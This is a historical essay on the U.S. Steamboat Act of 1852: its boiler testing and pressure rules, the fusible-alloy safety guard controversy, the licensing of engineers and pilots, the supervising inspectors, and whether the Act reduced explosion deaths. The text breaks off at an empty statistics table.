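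The 1852 Act on passenger steamers has forty-four sections and fills fourteen pages of the statute book, compared with three pages for the 1838 Act. It follows Congress's *An Act making Appropriations for the Transportation of the United States Mail*, which Fillmore approved on the same day.

Suppose that in January 1853 a Cincinnati company owned a side-wheeler of 400 tons, 200 feet long, that carried passengers to New Orleans. The new rules had just come into force on the western rivers. Owners had petitioned for more time, and on 7 January Congress let inspectors give a boat up to ninety extra days if its failure to meet the rules was not the owner's fault. Once any extension ran out, the company needed a certificate.

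### Inspecting the hull

The owner or captain applied in writing to the local board at Cincinnati, which had one inspector for hulls and one for boilers. The 1838 Act had allowed the same person to inspect both. Mashaw reports that by 1848 the Commissioner of Patents had found almost nobody who understood both hulls and boilers, and that captains sought out the inspectors who knew least about their boat's defects. Because steamboats travelled so far, captains could also look for a lenient inspector in another port. The 1852 Act had each board inspect the steamers of its own district, so the Cincinnati company had to apply to the Cincinnati board.

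The inspector of hulls decided whether the boat was strong enough for its work and could order a trial run. He also checked its equipment. A 400-ton boat needed two fire pumps, each with a hose at least two-thirds the length of the boat, or about 133 feet on a 200-foot boat. It needed twenty fire buckets, five axes, and a way for passengers on the lower deck to reach the upper one. Wood had to be at least eighteen inches from hot metal unless air or water between them would prevent a fire.

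River steamers now also had to carry a metal lifeboat that could support fifty people, counting those holding on to the outside. A 400-ton steamer needed only one, along with an ordinary boat, however many passengers it carried. Everyone else would depend on the life-preservers or floats that the Act required for each passenger.

### Rating the boilers

The inspector of boilers examined the iron, the pipes, the spaces between the flues and the gauges, and then carried out a hydrostatic test. The Act gave him a standard for comparison. A new boiler 42 inches in diameter, well made from good quarter-inch plate, could work at no more than 110 psi, and he had to test it at one and a half times that pressure, or 165 psi. The stress in the plate, which is the pressure times the radius divided by the thickness, is:

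- at 110 psi: 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25 = 9,240 psi
- at 165 psi: 165 × 21 ÷ 0.25 = 13,860 psi

A seam with a single row of rivets in good iron could withstand a stress of about 28,000 psi. That was about three times the stress in the standard boiler at its working pressure and about twice the stress during the test, but only 1.7 times the stress when the same boiler ran at 200 psi.

Inspectors had to rate other high-pressure boilers "according to their strength compared with this standard". At the same pressure, a wider boiler puts more stress on its plate, so it had to work at a lower pressure. Scaled from the standard of 110 psi for a 42-inch boiler, the limit for a 48-inch boiler of quarter-inch plate was 110 × 42 ÷ 48, or about 96 psi. Thinner plate also lowered the rating proportionally.

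| Boiler | Working pressure | Test pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 36 inches, quarter-inch plate | 128 psi | 193 psi |
| 42 inches, quarter-inch plate | 110 psi | 165 psi |
| 48 inches, quarter-inch plate | 96 psi | 144 psi |
| 42 inches, three-sixteenths plate | 82.5 psi | 124 psi |

The stress at the working pressure is 9,240 psi in every row. The last row could apply only to a boiler built before the Act, since new 42-inch boilers had to have plate at least a quarter of an inch thick.

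The rating for the 36-inch boiler is less certain than the others. The Act also capped the test pressure for high-pressure boilers at 165 psi, and a boiler tested at that pressure could work at no more than 110 psi. Under the Act, no new boiler was to be rated "above this standard", which might refer to 110 psi or to the strength of the standard boiler. Section 14 refers to the maximum pressure allowed for boilers "of greater or less diameter", which suggests that Congress expected the limit to vary. Mashaw reports that the supervising inspectors soon issued more detailed rules relating diameter to working pressure.

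Some accounts say that the Act limited every boiler to 110 psi, which was too high for wide boilers and old, thin ones. Bernhardt's text does the same, although his footnote ties the figure to the 42-inch boiler. Other accounts give a limit of 150 psi, which does not appear in the Act.

Under a different rule, low-pressure boilers could work at three-quarters of the pressure they had withstood in the test, so one tested at 40 psi could work at 30. The Act applied this rule only to low-pressure boilers, though Mashaw describes it as the rule for all boilers. An inspector who distrusted a low-pressure boiler could set a lower limit if he stated his reasons in the certificate.

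The Franklin Institute had proposed testing boilers at three times their working pressure. Mashaw could find no scientific evidence behind Congress's decision to halve the proposed test pressure. But the higher test could have ruined sound boilers, unless owners had double-riveted the seams or accepted much lower working pressures. At three times 110 psi, the stress in a standard boiler would be 27,720 psi, almost enough to tear a single-riveted seam.

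The weaker test also gave less protection. A boiler that only just survived 165 psi had a safety margin of 1.5 at its working pressure on the day of the test, and rust could reduce that margin before the next test. Because the test used cold water, it could not show how the iron would behave if a flue ran dry and overheated.

The pressure limit reduced the power owners could get from their engines. An engine designed for 200 psi needed a cylinder about a third wider to produce the same force at 110 psi. An owner who doubted his boilers could ask for a less severe test, but he then had to run his boat at a lower pressure.

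### Valves, water and iron

The 1852 Act regulated how much pressure the safety valve could hold, instead of telling crews to open it at stops. Inspectors decided how many valves a boat needed and recorded the weight allowed on each. They could also take one valve "wholly from the control" of the crew if they thought it necessary. Mashaw describes this valve as enclosed in a locked steel grate, but the Act does not mention a grate and did not require the locked valve. A later act required at least one extra valve on every steamer, set no more than 2 psi above the working pressure and secured by the inspector.

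Anyone who deliberately overloaded a safety valve could face a $200 fine and up to eighteen months in prison, "whether acting under orders or not". An engineer who did so on the captain's orders could still be punished, and so could the captain.

The rule on boiler water dealt with the danger at landings more directly. A boat had to have a reliable way to feed its boilers "whether such vessel is in motion or not", which for most owners would have meant a pump with its own engine. The water in high-pressure boilers had to be at least four inches above the flues.

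In a standard boiler, four inches of water above the flues weighed about 2,000 pounds, four times as much as the one inch western engineers had commonly kept, so the flues stayed covered much longer if the supply of fresh water stopped. An engineer who let the level fall below three inches could be fined $100, unless it fell because of an unavoidable accident. If the boiler exploded as a result, he also faced six to eighteen months in prison. The captain faced the same penalties if he had ordered or allowed the low water.

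The Act also required fusible alloy on the flues of high-pressure boilers. In a boiler containing both water and steam, the temperature rises with the pressure, from about 344 degrees Fahrenheit at 110 psi to 350 degrees at 120 psi. An alloy that melted at the right temperature could therefore warn of excessive pressure as well as a dry flue. The alloy on the two outside boilers of a row had to melt at the temperature for the highest pressure allowed, and the alloy on the boilers between them at the temperature for 10 psi more. The outside boilers probably had the lower melting point because their flues were the first to lose water when a boat leaned.

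This rule required more precision than the alloys had. The two settings were only about six degrees apart, and the Franklin Institute had found that steam pressure changed the melting point. An engineer running at his legal limit could also expect the alloy on his outside boilers to melt. Congress allowed more room for new boilers, whose alloys could melt at 10 psi above the working pressure on outside boilers and 20 psi above it on inside ones. Its later act set a maximum melting point of 445 degrees, about 100 degrees hotter than steam at 110 psi. An alloy that melted near that maximum could still warn of a dry flue but was no longer much use as a check on pressure.

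The law also required ironmakers to stamp boiler plate with their name, the place of manufacture, the quality of the iron and whether they had hammered it. If possible, the stamp had to remain visible on the finished boiler. Making or using a steamboat boiler of unstamped iron carried a fine of $500, and forging a stamp could lead to two years in prison. The stamp could show who had made a bad plate that burst, but the manufacturer was describing his own iron, so the inspector also had to satisfy himself that it was as good as iron made with charcoal.

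### The certificate and the year after it

If both inspectors approved the boat, they swore to a certificate. Stein's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* (1992) describes it as a large printed sheet, often about 10 by 16 inches and decorated with engraving. On it, the inspectors had to record each boiler's size, material and thickness, the test pressure, the maximum working pressure and the load on every safety valve, as well as the number of berths and the boat's intended route. An inspector who knowingly certified something false faced a fine of up to $500, six months in prison, or both.

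On a route of 500 miles or more, the certificate also limited the number of deck passengers. A captain who took more forfeited their fares and owed $10 for each extra passenger to anyone who sued him. The captain also had to keep a list of everyone who came aboard and where they landed. Such a list could have identified the passengers who died on the Knoxville.

The board gave the certificate to the collector, the chief customs officer of the port. He now had a clear duty to withhold the boat's annual licence until he had satisfactory evidence that it met all the Act's requirements. The collector kept the original and gave the company two certified copies, one of which it had to post where passengers would see it. Carrying passengers without a posted copy brought a $100 fine for each offence.

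Owners still paid for inspection, but they now paid the collector. The annual fee was $25 for the Cincinnati boat, up from $15 under the old law, and $35 for the largest steamers. The inspector's salary did not depend on the fee, so he no longer lost money by failing a boat. If he took any other payment for his work, he could lose his post and go to prison.

The Act reduced full boiler inspections from two a year to one, but between them inspectors had to examine arriving and departing steamers often enough to notice neglect or new defects. For example, an inspector at New Orleans could board a boat from Cincinnati without notice. If he found a leaking seam, he had to tell the captain in writing what to repair. The captain could ask the full local board for its opinion, and then appeal to the district's supervising inspector. Repairs could usually wait until the boat reached a more convenient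 port, if the journey there was safe.

The order would still apply when the boat returned to Cincinnati, since the board there could not change it unless the boat's condition had got worse. But if the captain ignored the order, the inspector had no clear power to keep the boat in port, and the law had no clause allowing him to withdraw its certificate during the year. Instead, the captain and owner became liable for any harm to passengers that the defect caused, and the collector sent the boat's name to the other ports.

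Engineers, pilots and mates had to help the inspectors and point out defects in the boat. They also had to report any accident that damaged the boat badly enough to endanger life, and an engineer or pilot who failed to lost his licence. Under the new law, the engineer who feared the Blue Ridge's boilers in 1848 would have had to tell an inspector who examined the boat, though he would still have risked his job.

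If the board refused the boat a certificate, it had to put its reasons in writing. The company then had thirty days to ask the supervising inspector to examine the case afresh. No board could inspect the boat again until the company had dealt with the objections. Running the boat with passengers in the meantime carried the same penalties as running without a licence.

Under Section 30, owners and masters had to pay for passengers' injuries and lost baggage if the accident happened because they had broken the Act's rules or ignored a known defect. Passengers could also sue a careless engineer or pilot directly. These remedies were less generous to passengers than the presumption of negligence in the 1838 Act, which courts may have continued to apply.

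### Licensing engineers and pilots

Owners could no longer hire an engineer on his word alone. The local board had to examine each applicant and be satisfied with his "character, habits of life, knowledge, and experience". The Commissioner of Patents had recommended a compulsory course of training and a strict examination, as the army and navy required of their surgeons. Congress required neither a course nor a standard set of questions, so the difficulty of the examination could vary from port to port.

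Successful engineers received one-year certificates that assigned them to a class. Pilots also had to satisfy the board of their skill and trustworthiness, and their licences covered only the waters that the board named. Each man paid $5 for his first licence and $1 for each renewal, and swore to carry out his duties honestly. An owner who employed an unlicensed man could be fined $100, and so could the man himself. However, a boat that lost a licensed engineer or pilot during a voyage through no fault of its own could use a substitute until it found another licensed man.

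The board could also summon witnesses to an inquiry and question them under oath. If it found that an engineer or pilot had endangered life through incompetence, negligence or misconduct, it had to suspend or revoke his licence immediately. The process was much quicker than a manslaughter trial and required no jury, but the penalty could still be severe for a man with no other trade. He had thirty days to appeal to the supervising inspector, who could restore the licence.

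Collectors had to send one another the names of everyone the boards had licensed, refused, suspended or struck off, and a board could not accept an engineer whom another had found unfit. These exchanges did not include San Francisco, presumably because it was so far away, so an engineer rejected in Cincinnati might have found work in California.

The 1852 law did not require captains to hold licences. *Officers Licenses*, a guide to the licensing records at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, dates the licensing of masters and chief mates to the 1871 Act. Leaving captains out was a large omission, because engineers often complained that captains had ordered them to run with low water or a weighted valve. A captain who gave such an order could go to prison, but no board could stop him from commanding another boat.

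Section 28 gave the engineers and pilots of river steamers some protection against their captains. If the pilot on watch thought it too dark or foggy to continue, or the engineer thought the machinery was unsafe, the boat had to stop as soon as it prudently could. The captain could overrule them, but he and the owners were then liable for any resulting injury to passengers, however carefully they had proceeded.

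### Who supervised the inspectors?

The Act created boards in twenty-five customs districts. The collector, the district judge and the supervising inspector chose the two members of each board, and the Secretary of the Treasury had to approve them. Salaries ranged from $2,000 a year for each inspector at New York and New Orleans to $200 in Vermont. An inspector in a small port would have needed another job, and Mashaw thinks Congress probably did not expect the inspectors to work full time.

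Many qualified people already had interests in steamboats, so the 1852 Act needed a rule on conflicts of interest. Unlike the 1838 Act, it let makers of engines and boilers serve as inspectors, but not in any case where they or a business associate had an interest. An inspection that broke this rule was void. Benjamin Crawford, the foundryman who had campaigned for the law, could therefore become a supervising inspector, as could Charles Copeland of New York, whom Bernhardt describes as a large manufacturer of naval vessels.

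The President appointed the nine supervising inspectors with the Senate's approval, at $1,500 a year plus travel expenses. Each oversaw the boards in one part of the country, visited boats, and inspected steamers in ports that had no board. If he suspected that a board had neglected its duty, he reported it to the Secretary of the Treasury, who had to investigate and could dismiss the inspectors responsible. All nine met at least once a year to make rules and settle differences between boards.

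Mashaw argues that the steamboat law of 1852 had much of the same machinery as the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which set up a commission to oversee railroads. Accounts of federal regulation in the United States often begin with the 1887 act. The steamboat inspectors made rules, issued licences and decided disputes, which are the main functions of a modern regulatory agency. Mashaw also believes that the 1852 law was the first federal statute to require officials to give written reasons for a decision.

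On paper, the law of 1852 gave the supervising inspectors only a narrow power to make rules, covering their own conduct, the local boards and how steamers should pass one another safely. But a boat needed a local board's approval to carry passengers, so in practice owners also had to meet any rule about what the boards should look for. The supervising inspectors were unsure how far this power went, and in the autumn of 1852 they asked the Attorney General whether they could guide boards in deciding how many passengers a boat might carry. He answered that a common rule was prudent because the boards had to certify a number.

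Mashaw also describes the inspectors as largely independent and writes that the Secretary of the Treasury had no authority to supervise them. This is an overstatement, because the Secretary approved and could dismiss local inspectors, supplied their testing instruments and prescribed the stamps for boiler iron. But he could not write the inspection rules or overturn a decision about a boat or an engineer.

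*Not Originally Intended*, a sceptical review of Mashaw's later book in the *Claremont Review of Books*, finds him too sympathetic to the administrative state in places but counts the steamboat chapter among the best. Pierce's *The Nineteenth Century Administrative State* (2010) calls nineteenth-century administration "relatively lawless but highly effective" and doubts that modern procedures have improved on it. The 1852 Act provided for sworn certificates, written reasons and fresh hearings on appeal, so "lawless" describes it poorly. But it allowed no appeal from the supervising inspector to a court, so an engineer who lost his licence depended on the fairness of a few officials.

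Congress also wanted evidence for future laws. Local inspectors had to report every May and November on the boats they had boarded. The supervising inspectors had to question experienced people about the causes of explosions, the merits of different valves and gauges, and whether the law should change. The Secretary of the Treasury had to publish the questions and report the answers to Congress with his recommendations. In their first annual report, in November 1853, the supervising inspectors asked Congress to bring ferries, tugs and freight boats under the Act.

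## How did inspection and licensing work in practice?

In January 1853 Davis Embree, the new supervising inspector at St. Louis, announced in the newspapers that he would visit the Mississippi ports to certify boats and license their officers. He warned that the Act was "very rigid" and that ignorance of it would be no excuse. The federal government had hardly any officers there. Bernhardt, who worked from the Treasury's correspondence with its inspectors, counts about 45 customs officials on the western rivers in 1854, compared with more than 2,600 in the eastern and Gulf districts.

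Embree had been a brewer in Cincinnati before he became a steamboat owner and captain. John Shallcross, the supervising inspector at Louisville, was also a captain, and Charles Copeland, at New York, had designed engines for the navy. Most of the supervising inspectors also ran businesses. The local boiler inspectors came largely from the engineers' associations and often knew more about boilers than the supervising inspectors did.

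In its first three months, the Louisville board certified 72 vessels and licensed 176 pilots and 263 engineers and assistants, or nearly one boat and about six men every working day. To examine a boiler properly, an inspector had to climb inside with a lantern, look for cracks, rust, patches and missing braces, and then carry out the hydrostatic test. If the two inspectors did all this, they could not have spent long on each applicant for a licence.

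Some inspectors could not test boilers because they had no pumps. The supervising inspectors asked the Treasury for 35 sets of instruments in November 1852, but Alfred Guthrie, in Chicago, was still asking for a pump the following April. The Act also provided no money for local offices, so inspectors kept their instruments in customs warehouses and held accident inquiries in steamboat saloons. In December 1856 the Baltimore inspectors reported a broken pump and asked for half a cord of firewood to heat their office.

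Scientific American complained in *Steamboat Inspectors* (30 July 1853) that the New York inspectors had been "too free and easy" with owners, and that most steamboats there still did not meet the Act's requirements. It also named the wrong man as chief inspector. Copeland visited the editors, who printed his reply on 20 August in a second notice with the same title. He said that other government officers had failed to supply proper instruments. He also showed the editors the section of the Act that exempted ferries and tugs, so some of the boats they had in mind may not have needed inspection.

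### Examining the engineers

A list of examination questions survives from about 1853. Inspectors asked candidates to calculate the strength of a 42-inch boiler with two 16-inch flues, and what they would do first if they found the water low. They also asked what air and water were made of, whether the boiling point of water could show the height of a mountain, and about the candidate's drinking habits. The Louisville board issued six licences a day, so it probably did not ask every candidate all the questions.

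Inspectors seem to have refused more men for drinking than for ignorance. Crawford, the supervising inspector at Pittsburgh, wrote in February 1853 that his inspectors had refused "a good many" heavy drinkers at Cincinnati, and a note in the supervising inspectors' 1855 report gives intemperance as the usual reason for refusing a licence. The boards also punished licensed men. James Curry, a local inspector at New Orleans, reported in November 1854 that he had revoked the licences of twelve engineers in a year, mostly for loading safety valves or fastening down alarms. In March 1853 the Cincinnati board cited fourteen captains and others for employing unlicensed pilots and engineers.

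The Cincinnati board also revoked the licence of a pilot named Thomas Hamilton, who had stopped for a drink at every landing on a Fourth of July trip. The inspectors had known him for twenty years and reported that he had once let go of the wheel to shoot at the pilot of a passing boat. Embree called the trip a "mere fourth of July frolic" and warned Crawford that the public would revolt against such "monstrous" power. Crawford replied that Hamilton could have appealed but had not. Hamilton sued the inspectors for $5,000 and lost.

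Embree's worry was reasonable, though he had chosen a bad case. In 1855 the New York board refused to examine an engineer named Edward Barnay until he had settled a complaint the board itself had made against him. A man acting for Barnay asked the Treasury Secretary whether a citizen must "fold his arms and go to the poor house" because an inspector chose to persecute him. At St. Louis in 1859, Charles Ross, who had replaced Embree, barred the engineer Robert Hood from the steamboat City of Memphis after Hood carried too much steam. Another engineer swore that Hood said his five children were crying for bread, and that Ross answered that his power was absolute. Hood's employer, Captain William Kountz, had been hiring men whose licences the boards had revoked, and Ross said Kountz could get rid of the inspectors only by killing them.

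Memphis had no board, so its engineers and pilots had to travel 310 miles to St. Louis or 460 to New Orleans to apply for a license. Twenty of them complained to the President that inspectors in those cities sometimes turned them away because nobody there knew them.

Owners also weakened the system of grading engineers. The supervising inspectors had adopted a scheme from the Cincinnati board that sorted engineers into three classes and reserved the best for large boats. Leonard Harbaugh, a Cincinnati engineer, complained in 1858 that second engineers on Ohio River boats also had to do the carpenter's job, so whenever the hull struck something, they left the engine to a "striker", a beginner of the lowest class.

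Licensing also gave engineers and pilots more bargaining power, since owners could no longer replace them with unlicensed workers. In 1857 pilots on the Mississippi and engineers in Alabama banded together to raise their pay. The Treasury called this an unlawful conspiracy. In the Alabama case it wanted the ringleaders to lose their licences, which meant using a system Congress had created to protect passengers to hold down wages.

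### Engineers and politicians

The engineers' associations had failed to get control of licensing from Congress, but they gained much of it in practice because their members sat on the local boards and decided who could compete with their old colleagues. When the Treasury considered replacing Andrew Watson, the boiler inspector at Pittsburgh, in 1853, 51 engineers wrote to support him, and he stayed. Bernhardt finds that engineers attacked supervising inspectors but not local ones. This is mostly right, although his index of the letters includes an 1857 complaint from engineers and pilots that the boiler inspector at New Orleans was incompetent.

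The associations had less influence over the supervising inspectors, whom the President appointed. Fillmore had chosen mostly Whigs. Franklin Pierce, a Democrat, took office in March 1853, and by the end of 1854 his administration had replaced the supervisors in five of the nine districts. Alfred Guthrie, who had helped write the law, lost his post to Isaac Lewis. Guthrie told Pierce that Lewis could not stop a steam engine to save his life. Guthrie had an obvious grievance, but a steamboat owner also complained Lewis had refused to test his boilers, and suspected Lewis did not know how. An engineer's handbill urged crews to "apply the test fearlessly" by asking Lewis to start or stop an engine.

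Crawford was a Whig too, but he persuaded the Treasury that he was a loyal Democrat and kept his post until 1861. His worst trouble began when the Fanny Fern exploded in January 1858. He cleared the boat's first engineer and blamed the second, but Watson and John Dickey, his local inspectors at Pittsburgh, thought the first engineer was at fault. Treasury Secretary Howell Cobb sided with Crawford and dismissed both inspectors, who published a 70-page pamphlet accusing Crawford of nepotism. Dozens of engineers and engine builders then asked President Buchanan to remove Crawford, saying he had no experience on steamboats.

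### Pressure and iron

In April 1853 Alfred Guthrie wrote to the Treasury that pressures on the western rivers were "unlimited" and that many boats were running at 175 to 200 psi. He blamed the missing pumps, which gave captains an excuse, and said he had no power over what the local inspectors did. For the standard 42-inch boiler, the Act allowed 110 psi and a test at 165, so these boats may have been running daily above the test pressure. Some may still have been within the extra time Congress had allowed. In June Crawford was preparing to act against boats whose time had run out.

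Owners resisted because a lower pressure meant a larger cylinder or a slower boat. Before the Act passed, owners at Louisville had predicted that the trip up from New Orleans would take a month at 110 psi. Guthrie thought this absurd because owners could gear the paddle wheel to turn faster and do the same work. In November 1853 one board reported that its district had built 21 boats since January and that, according to their captains and engineers, these boats did more work than earlier ones on the same fuel. The board had an incentive to report good news, but the month-long trips do not seem to have happened.

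Inspectors allowed some boats to work above 110 psi. They issued pieces of fusible alloy stamped with the steam pressure at which the metal should melt, which the Act set at or slightly above the working pressure. Crawford ran out of alloy stamped 160 in June 1853. In May 1854 Embree asked for 100 pounds of alloy stamped 150 and 50 pounds stamped 160 for the boats at St. Louis, which implies that many of them were allowed to work at about 140 or 150 psi.

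That could be legal for a narrow boiler of thick plate. In August 1853 the supervising inspectors issued a table of pressures for boilers from 34 to 46 inches in diameter, with plate from three-sixteenths to five-sixteenths of an inch thick. Under the Act's rule, which scaled everything from the standard boiler, the strongest of these would rate at:

110 × (42 ÷ 34) × (5/16 ÷ 1/4) = about 170 psi

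The weakest boilers would be rated at about 75 psi. A boat running at 170 psi could therefore be within the rules or far outside them, depending on its boilers. The iron in a 34-inch boiler made of the thickest plate would be under no more stress at 170 psi than the iron in the standard boiler at 110 psi, but the standard boiler at 170 psi would exceed its test pressure.

A boiler's rating was reliable only if its iron was as strong as the stamp indicated. In 1853 the Treasury refused to let a manufacturer paint his plates instead of stamping them, but it could not prevent false stamps. The supervising inspectors reported fraudulent stamping in 1858, and in 1859 described it as extensive and hard to prosecute. The hydrostatic test gave little protection because it put only about half as much stress on a boiler as a seam in good iron could bear. Iron a quarter weaker than its stamp indicated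 would still pass, although the safety margin at the working pressure would fall from about 3 to 2.3.

Enforcement against owners was slow. Some painted a different name on each side of a boat to confuse the inspectors. The owner of the George Page, at Washington, ignored repair orders for so long that the Treasury questioned the cost of the Baltimore board's repeated trips. The board had reported him more than a year earlier, but nobody had taken him to court. In 1854 the supervising inspectors complained that the Act did not make clear who should bring such suits and provided no money for them. Insurers may have done more than the courts, because by 1854 some were refusing to cover boats that had not passed inspection.

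### The safety guard

The fiercest dispute was over a device that the Act did not mention. Cadwallader Evans, a son of the engine builder Oliver Evans, had spent twenty years improving his "safety guard". A closed metal tube went down into the boiler and rested on a flue. Fusible alloy in the bottom of the tube held the end of a spindle, and a weight pulled on the spindle. When the alloy softened, the spindle turned. This sounded an alarm in the $20 model, and opened the safety valve or let water onto the fires in the $75 and $150 models.

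The closed tube, which Bache had recommended after the Philadelphia experiments, kept the steam pressure from spoiling the alloy. The Act required alloy on the flues "in a suitable manner", and at first the supervising inspectors let owners and local boards choose the method. Many chose open tubes, which did not protect the alloy from the pressure.

William Gouge, an economic historian who became a Treasury clerk, had read Evans's 1850 treatise on boiler explosions and concluded that only a closed tube was "suitable". He and Treasury Secretary James Guthrie (no relation to Alfred) wanted a safeguard that would work even if the engineer was careless. Their case grew stronger early in 1854, when an explosion on the Kate Kearney killed 15 people and a collapsed flue on the Reindeer killed 38. In April the supervising inspectors met in Washington and forbade any fitting that exposed the alloy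 to steam pressure. They avoided naming Evans so as not to grant him a monopoly, but his guard was the obvious way to comply, and he had promised not to raise the price.

The Treasury then had to supply an alloy that melted at the right temperature. The Washington Navy Yard tried first, but its samples varied by as much as 40 psi. Gouge offered to buy alloy from Evans at a dollar a pound, but Evans wanted $1,500 a year plus expenses. So the Treasury turned to James Booth, a chemist at the United States Mint in Philadelphia. In September 1854 Gouge suggested that Crawford could quietly obtain some of Evans's alloy for Booth to analyse. Evans died about this time, and his widow, Jane, offered to make the alloy herself.

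Booth had trouble making alloys that melted sharply at the temperatures of high-pressure steam. A mixture of tin and lead melts sharply only when it is a little under two-thirds tin, at about 361 degrees, the temperature of steam at nearly 140 psi. Adding bismuth lowered the melting point, and he was satisfied with the alloys he made for pressures below 130 psi. Higher pressures required more lead, and the alloy could then stay pasty over a range of 65 degrees, which he reckoned corresponded to a difference of 100 psi in steam pressure. His table of melting points, finished in February 1855, stopped at 110 psi, though St. Louis was asking for alloy stamped 150 and 160.

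He shipped the alloy anyway, including pieces for high pressures. In trials aboard a steamboat in 1856, alloys stamped 140 and 150 melted at temperatures at least ten to fifteen degrees too high. At those pressures, fifteen degrees corresponds to about 30 psi, so an engineer who trusted the stamp could have gone well past his pressure limit before the guard went off.

James McCord, the boiler inspector at St. Louis, collected reports from some eighty boats and found that the alloy in the guards melted 10 to 30 psi away from the stamped pressure. Gouge replied that McCord had misunderstood the guard, which responded to heat and was supposed to go off at a lower pressure if the water was low. Thomas Haldeman, the captain who had seen the Knoxville explode, had watched a guard go off at 150 psi with plenty of water in the boiler, and at 50 psi with the water low enough to expose the flues.

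Gouge was right about the principle. The guard could warn of dry flues even with a poor alloy, because bare iron over a fire gets hundreds of degrees too hot. But it was an unreliable check on steam pressure, as McCord complained. The Act had tied the alloy's melting point to the working pressure, so a guard with an imperfect alloy could go off during normal operation or fail to warn of high pressure.

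Engineers called the guard a "humbug" and a nuisance. The Wheeling association reported in 1854 that the alloy needed more heat to melt the second time than the first, and called it a "perfect failure". The St. Louis association, which spoke for 280 engineers, argued that chemists disagreed about melting points and that small impurities changed them. It also argued that the government now examined engineers and held them responsible, so a machine that acted without them was no longer necessary.

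Engineers also feared that a device that monitored the boiler would let owners hire lower-paid men. They disliked the patent too, because it stopped their own workshops from making or improving the guard. In 1854, steamboat men in Pittsburgh and Cincinnati asked Congress to buy the patent and make the guard free to everyone, which suggests that this objection was separate from the one about the alloy. Owners mostly objected to the cost.

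Many engineers disabled the guard. Haldeman described how the one on the West Wind kept going off on a trip from St. Louis in 1842. The engineer weighed it down with the captain's consent, and the boat blew up. Supporters of the guard blamed nearly every failure on such tampering, while its opponents blamed the alloy. Explosions often left too little of the machinery to show who was right.

Bernhardt estimates that 300 to 400 boats had the guard by 1856, about half of those on the western rivers, up from 135 in 1852. He infers this from the number of alloy pieces the Treasury shipped, one for each guard. Some boats had a guard on every boiler, so the number of boats may have been much lower. Jane Evans complained in 1855 that inspectors at Pittsburgh and St. Louis were letting boats leave without guards, and that this had cost her $2,000.

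Local boards stopped ordering alloy at the end of 1856. By then the supervising inspectors wanted to replace it with plugs of pure tin, which was not patented. Tin also melts sharply, at about 450 degrees, so a plug would stay solid in ordinary running but could melt if the flue ran dry. Gouge objected that the change would in effect ban the safety guard, which he thought had performed flawlessly. Congress did not change the law.

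The steamboat Princess had a guard on each boiler when it exploded in Louisiana in February 1859. A grand jury found that the water had been low and that the second engineer was known for running at high steam pressure. The guards had gone off twice before, and Haldeman suspected that someone had tied them down. Crawford helped prosecute an engineer named Buffington over an explosion on the Panola that same year. Buffington pleaded guilty and paid a $200 fine. Crawford had recently tried to get rid of the alloy, but he now ordered 900 pounds of it.

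That autumn an engineer swore that Ross, at St. Louis, had told him to pour his guard "full of lead". Ross denied it, but told Cobb that the guards were useless and that his colleagues would probably abolish them. He also pointed out that neither the Act nor the supervising inspectors' rules named Evans's device. Cobb replied that there would be "anarchy instead of regular government" if each officer enforced only the laws he liked. The Act did require fusible alloy, and the supervising inspectors had no power to drop that requirement.

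Cobb could dismiss local inspectors, but he could not monitor every engine room himself. In January 1861 Jane Evans's agent pleaded with Congress to keep the alloy requirement. A year later an inspector with 22 years on the rivers wrote that the boatmen's "bitter prejudice" had made the alloy useless. The alloy guard soon disappeared, though Congress never decided to abandon it.

### What the inspectors told the public

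In their annual reports, the supervising inspectors described steady progress. In November 1853 they admitted that opposition had been strong at first, but said many former enemies of the law were now its friends. In 1854 they wrote that resistance had diminished further, and in 1857 that the law's good effect could "no longer be a matter of doubt". They also reported some bad news, including a year of serious disasters in 1858. Bernhardt thinks the optimism was largely Crawford's, since Crawford always stressed progress in public.

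The private letters are much gloomier, but they exaggerate in the other direction. People wrote to the Treasury when they had lost a licence, a sale or a post. Alfred Guthrie was fighting for his job when he described the whole system as "deranged" in April 1853. The letters rarely mention boats that passed their inspections without trouble.

Some claims in the annual reports are believable because they describe what people did with their own money. By 1855 owners of freight and towing boats, which the 1852 Act exempted, were asking for inspections, and by 1857 buyers of new boilers were writing the hydrostatic test into their contracts. These claims come from the inspectors, but Bernhardt also finds the test was popular with practical engineers, who had little to gain from pleasing the Treasury.

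The reports are least reliable on the safety guard. In November 1859, after meeting at New Orleans, the supervising inspectors wrote that licensed officers had stopped obstructing them and now cooperated. Six weeks later Crawford told Cobb that the supervising inspectors, the local inspectors and the river men had all opposed the guards, and that he had found the rule very hard to enforce. Ross had already warned Cobb that he did not expect the board to publish what its members had said at New Orleans about the guards.

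## Did inspection make steamboats safer?

John Burke's 1966 article *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* gave what became the usual answer. As Langlois and colleagues summarise it, owners left to themselves had failed to make steamboats safe. Public anger over the deaths, and pressure from people who understood machinery, slowly weakened the belief that owners' self-interest would protect passengers, and increasingly enlightened federal laws took over. Langlois and colleagues call this "a kind of Whig history", a historian's term, unrelated to the American party, for presenting the past as steady progress towards the present. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper on the steamboat laws, makes the same argument and credits the laws with having "dramatically reduced" explosions and deaths.

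Official figures from 1857 show an 80 percent fall in deaths after the 1852 Act, but they probably overstate the drop. The government had accounts of 1,571 deaths in the five years before the Act and counted 315 on the western rivers in the five years after it. Mashaw points out that the earlier total came from newspapers, which almost certainly exaggerated. In the late 1850s, newspapers reported nearly twice as many deaths as the local inspectors who investigated the accidents. The published figures also leave it unclear whether all 1,571 deaths happened on the western rivers.

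Denault's yearly figures allow a fairer comparison because he checked the whole period against the same directories. He counted 899 deaths from explosions on the western rivers from 1848 to 1852 and 232 from 1853 to 1857, a fall of 74 percent. The official totals may include other kinds of accident, but they fell by nearly as large a percentage.

The inspectors had also made their comparison at a favorable time, because explosions killed 346 people on the western rivers in the next three years, more than in the previous five. Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860*, which used figures from one of the principal inspectors, reported that explosions had killed far fewer people that year than in any other since the law took effect. It gave 80 deaths, then added 45 from a recent accident. The claim is hard to believe, since Denault counts only 20 deaths in 1856 and 36 in 1857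 on the rivers where most explosions happened.

### The risk per mile

None of these totals allows for traffic. Louis Hunter complained in 1949 that nobody could compare steamboats with modern transport because nobody knew how far their passengers had travelled. The economic historians Erik Haites, James Mak and Gary Walton later estimated the distances, and Denault revised their figures. Langlois and colleagues used them to work out the number of explosions and deaths per million person-miles in each year from 1825 to 1860. Grouping the years gives the following picture of the western rivers:

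| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
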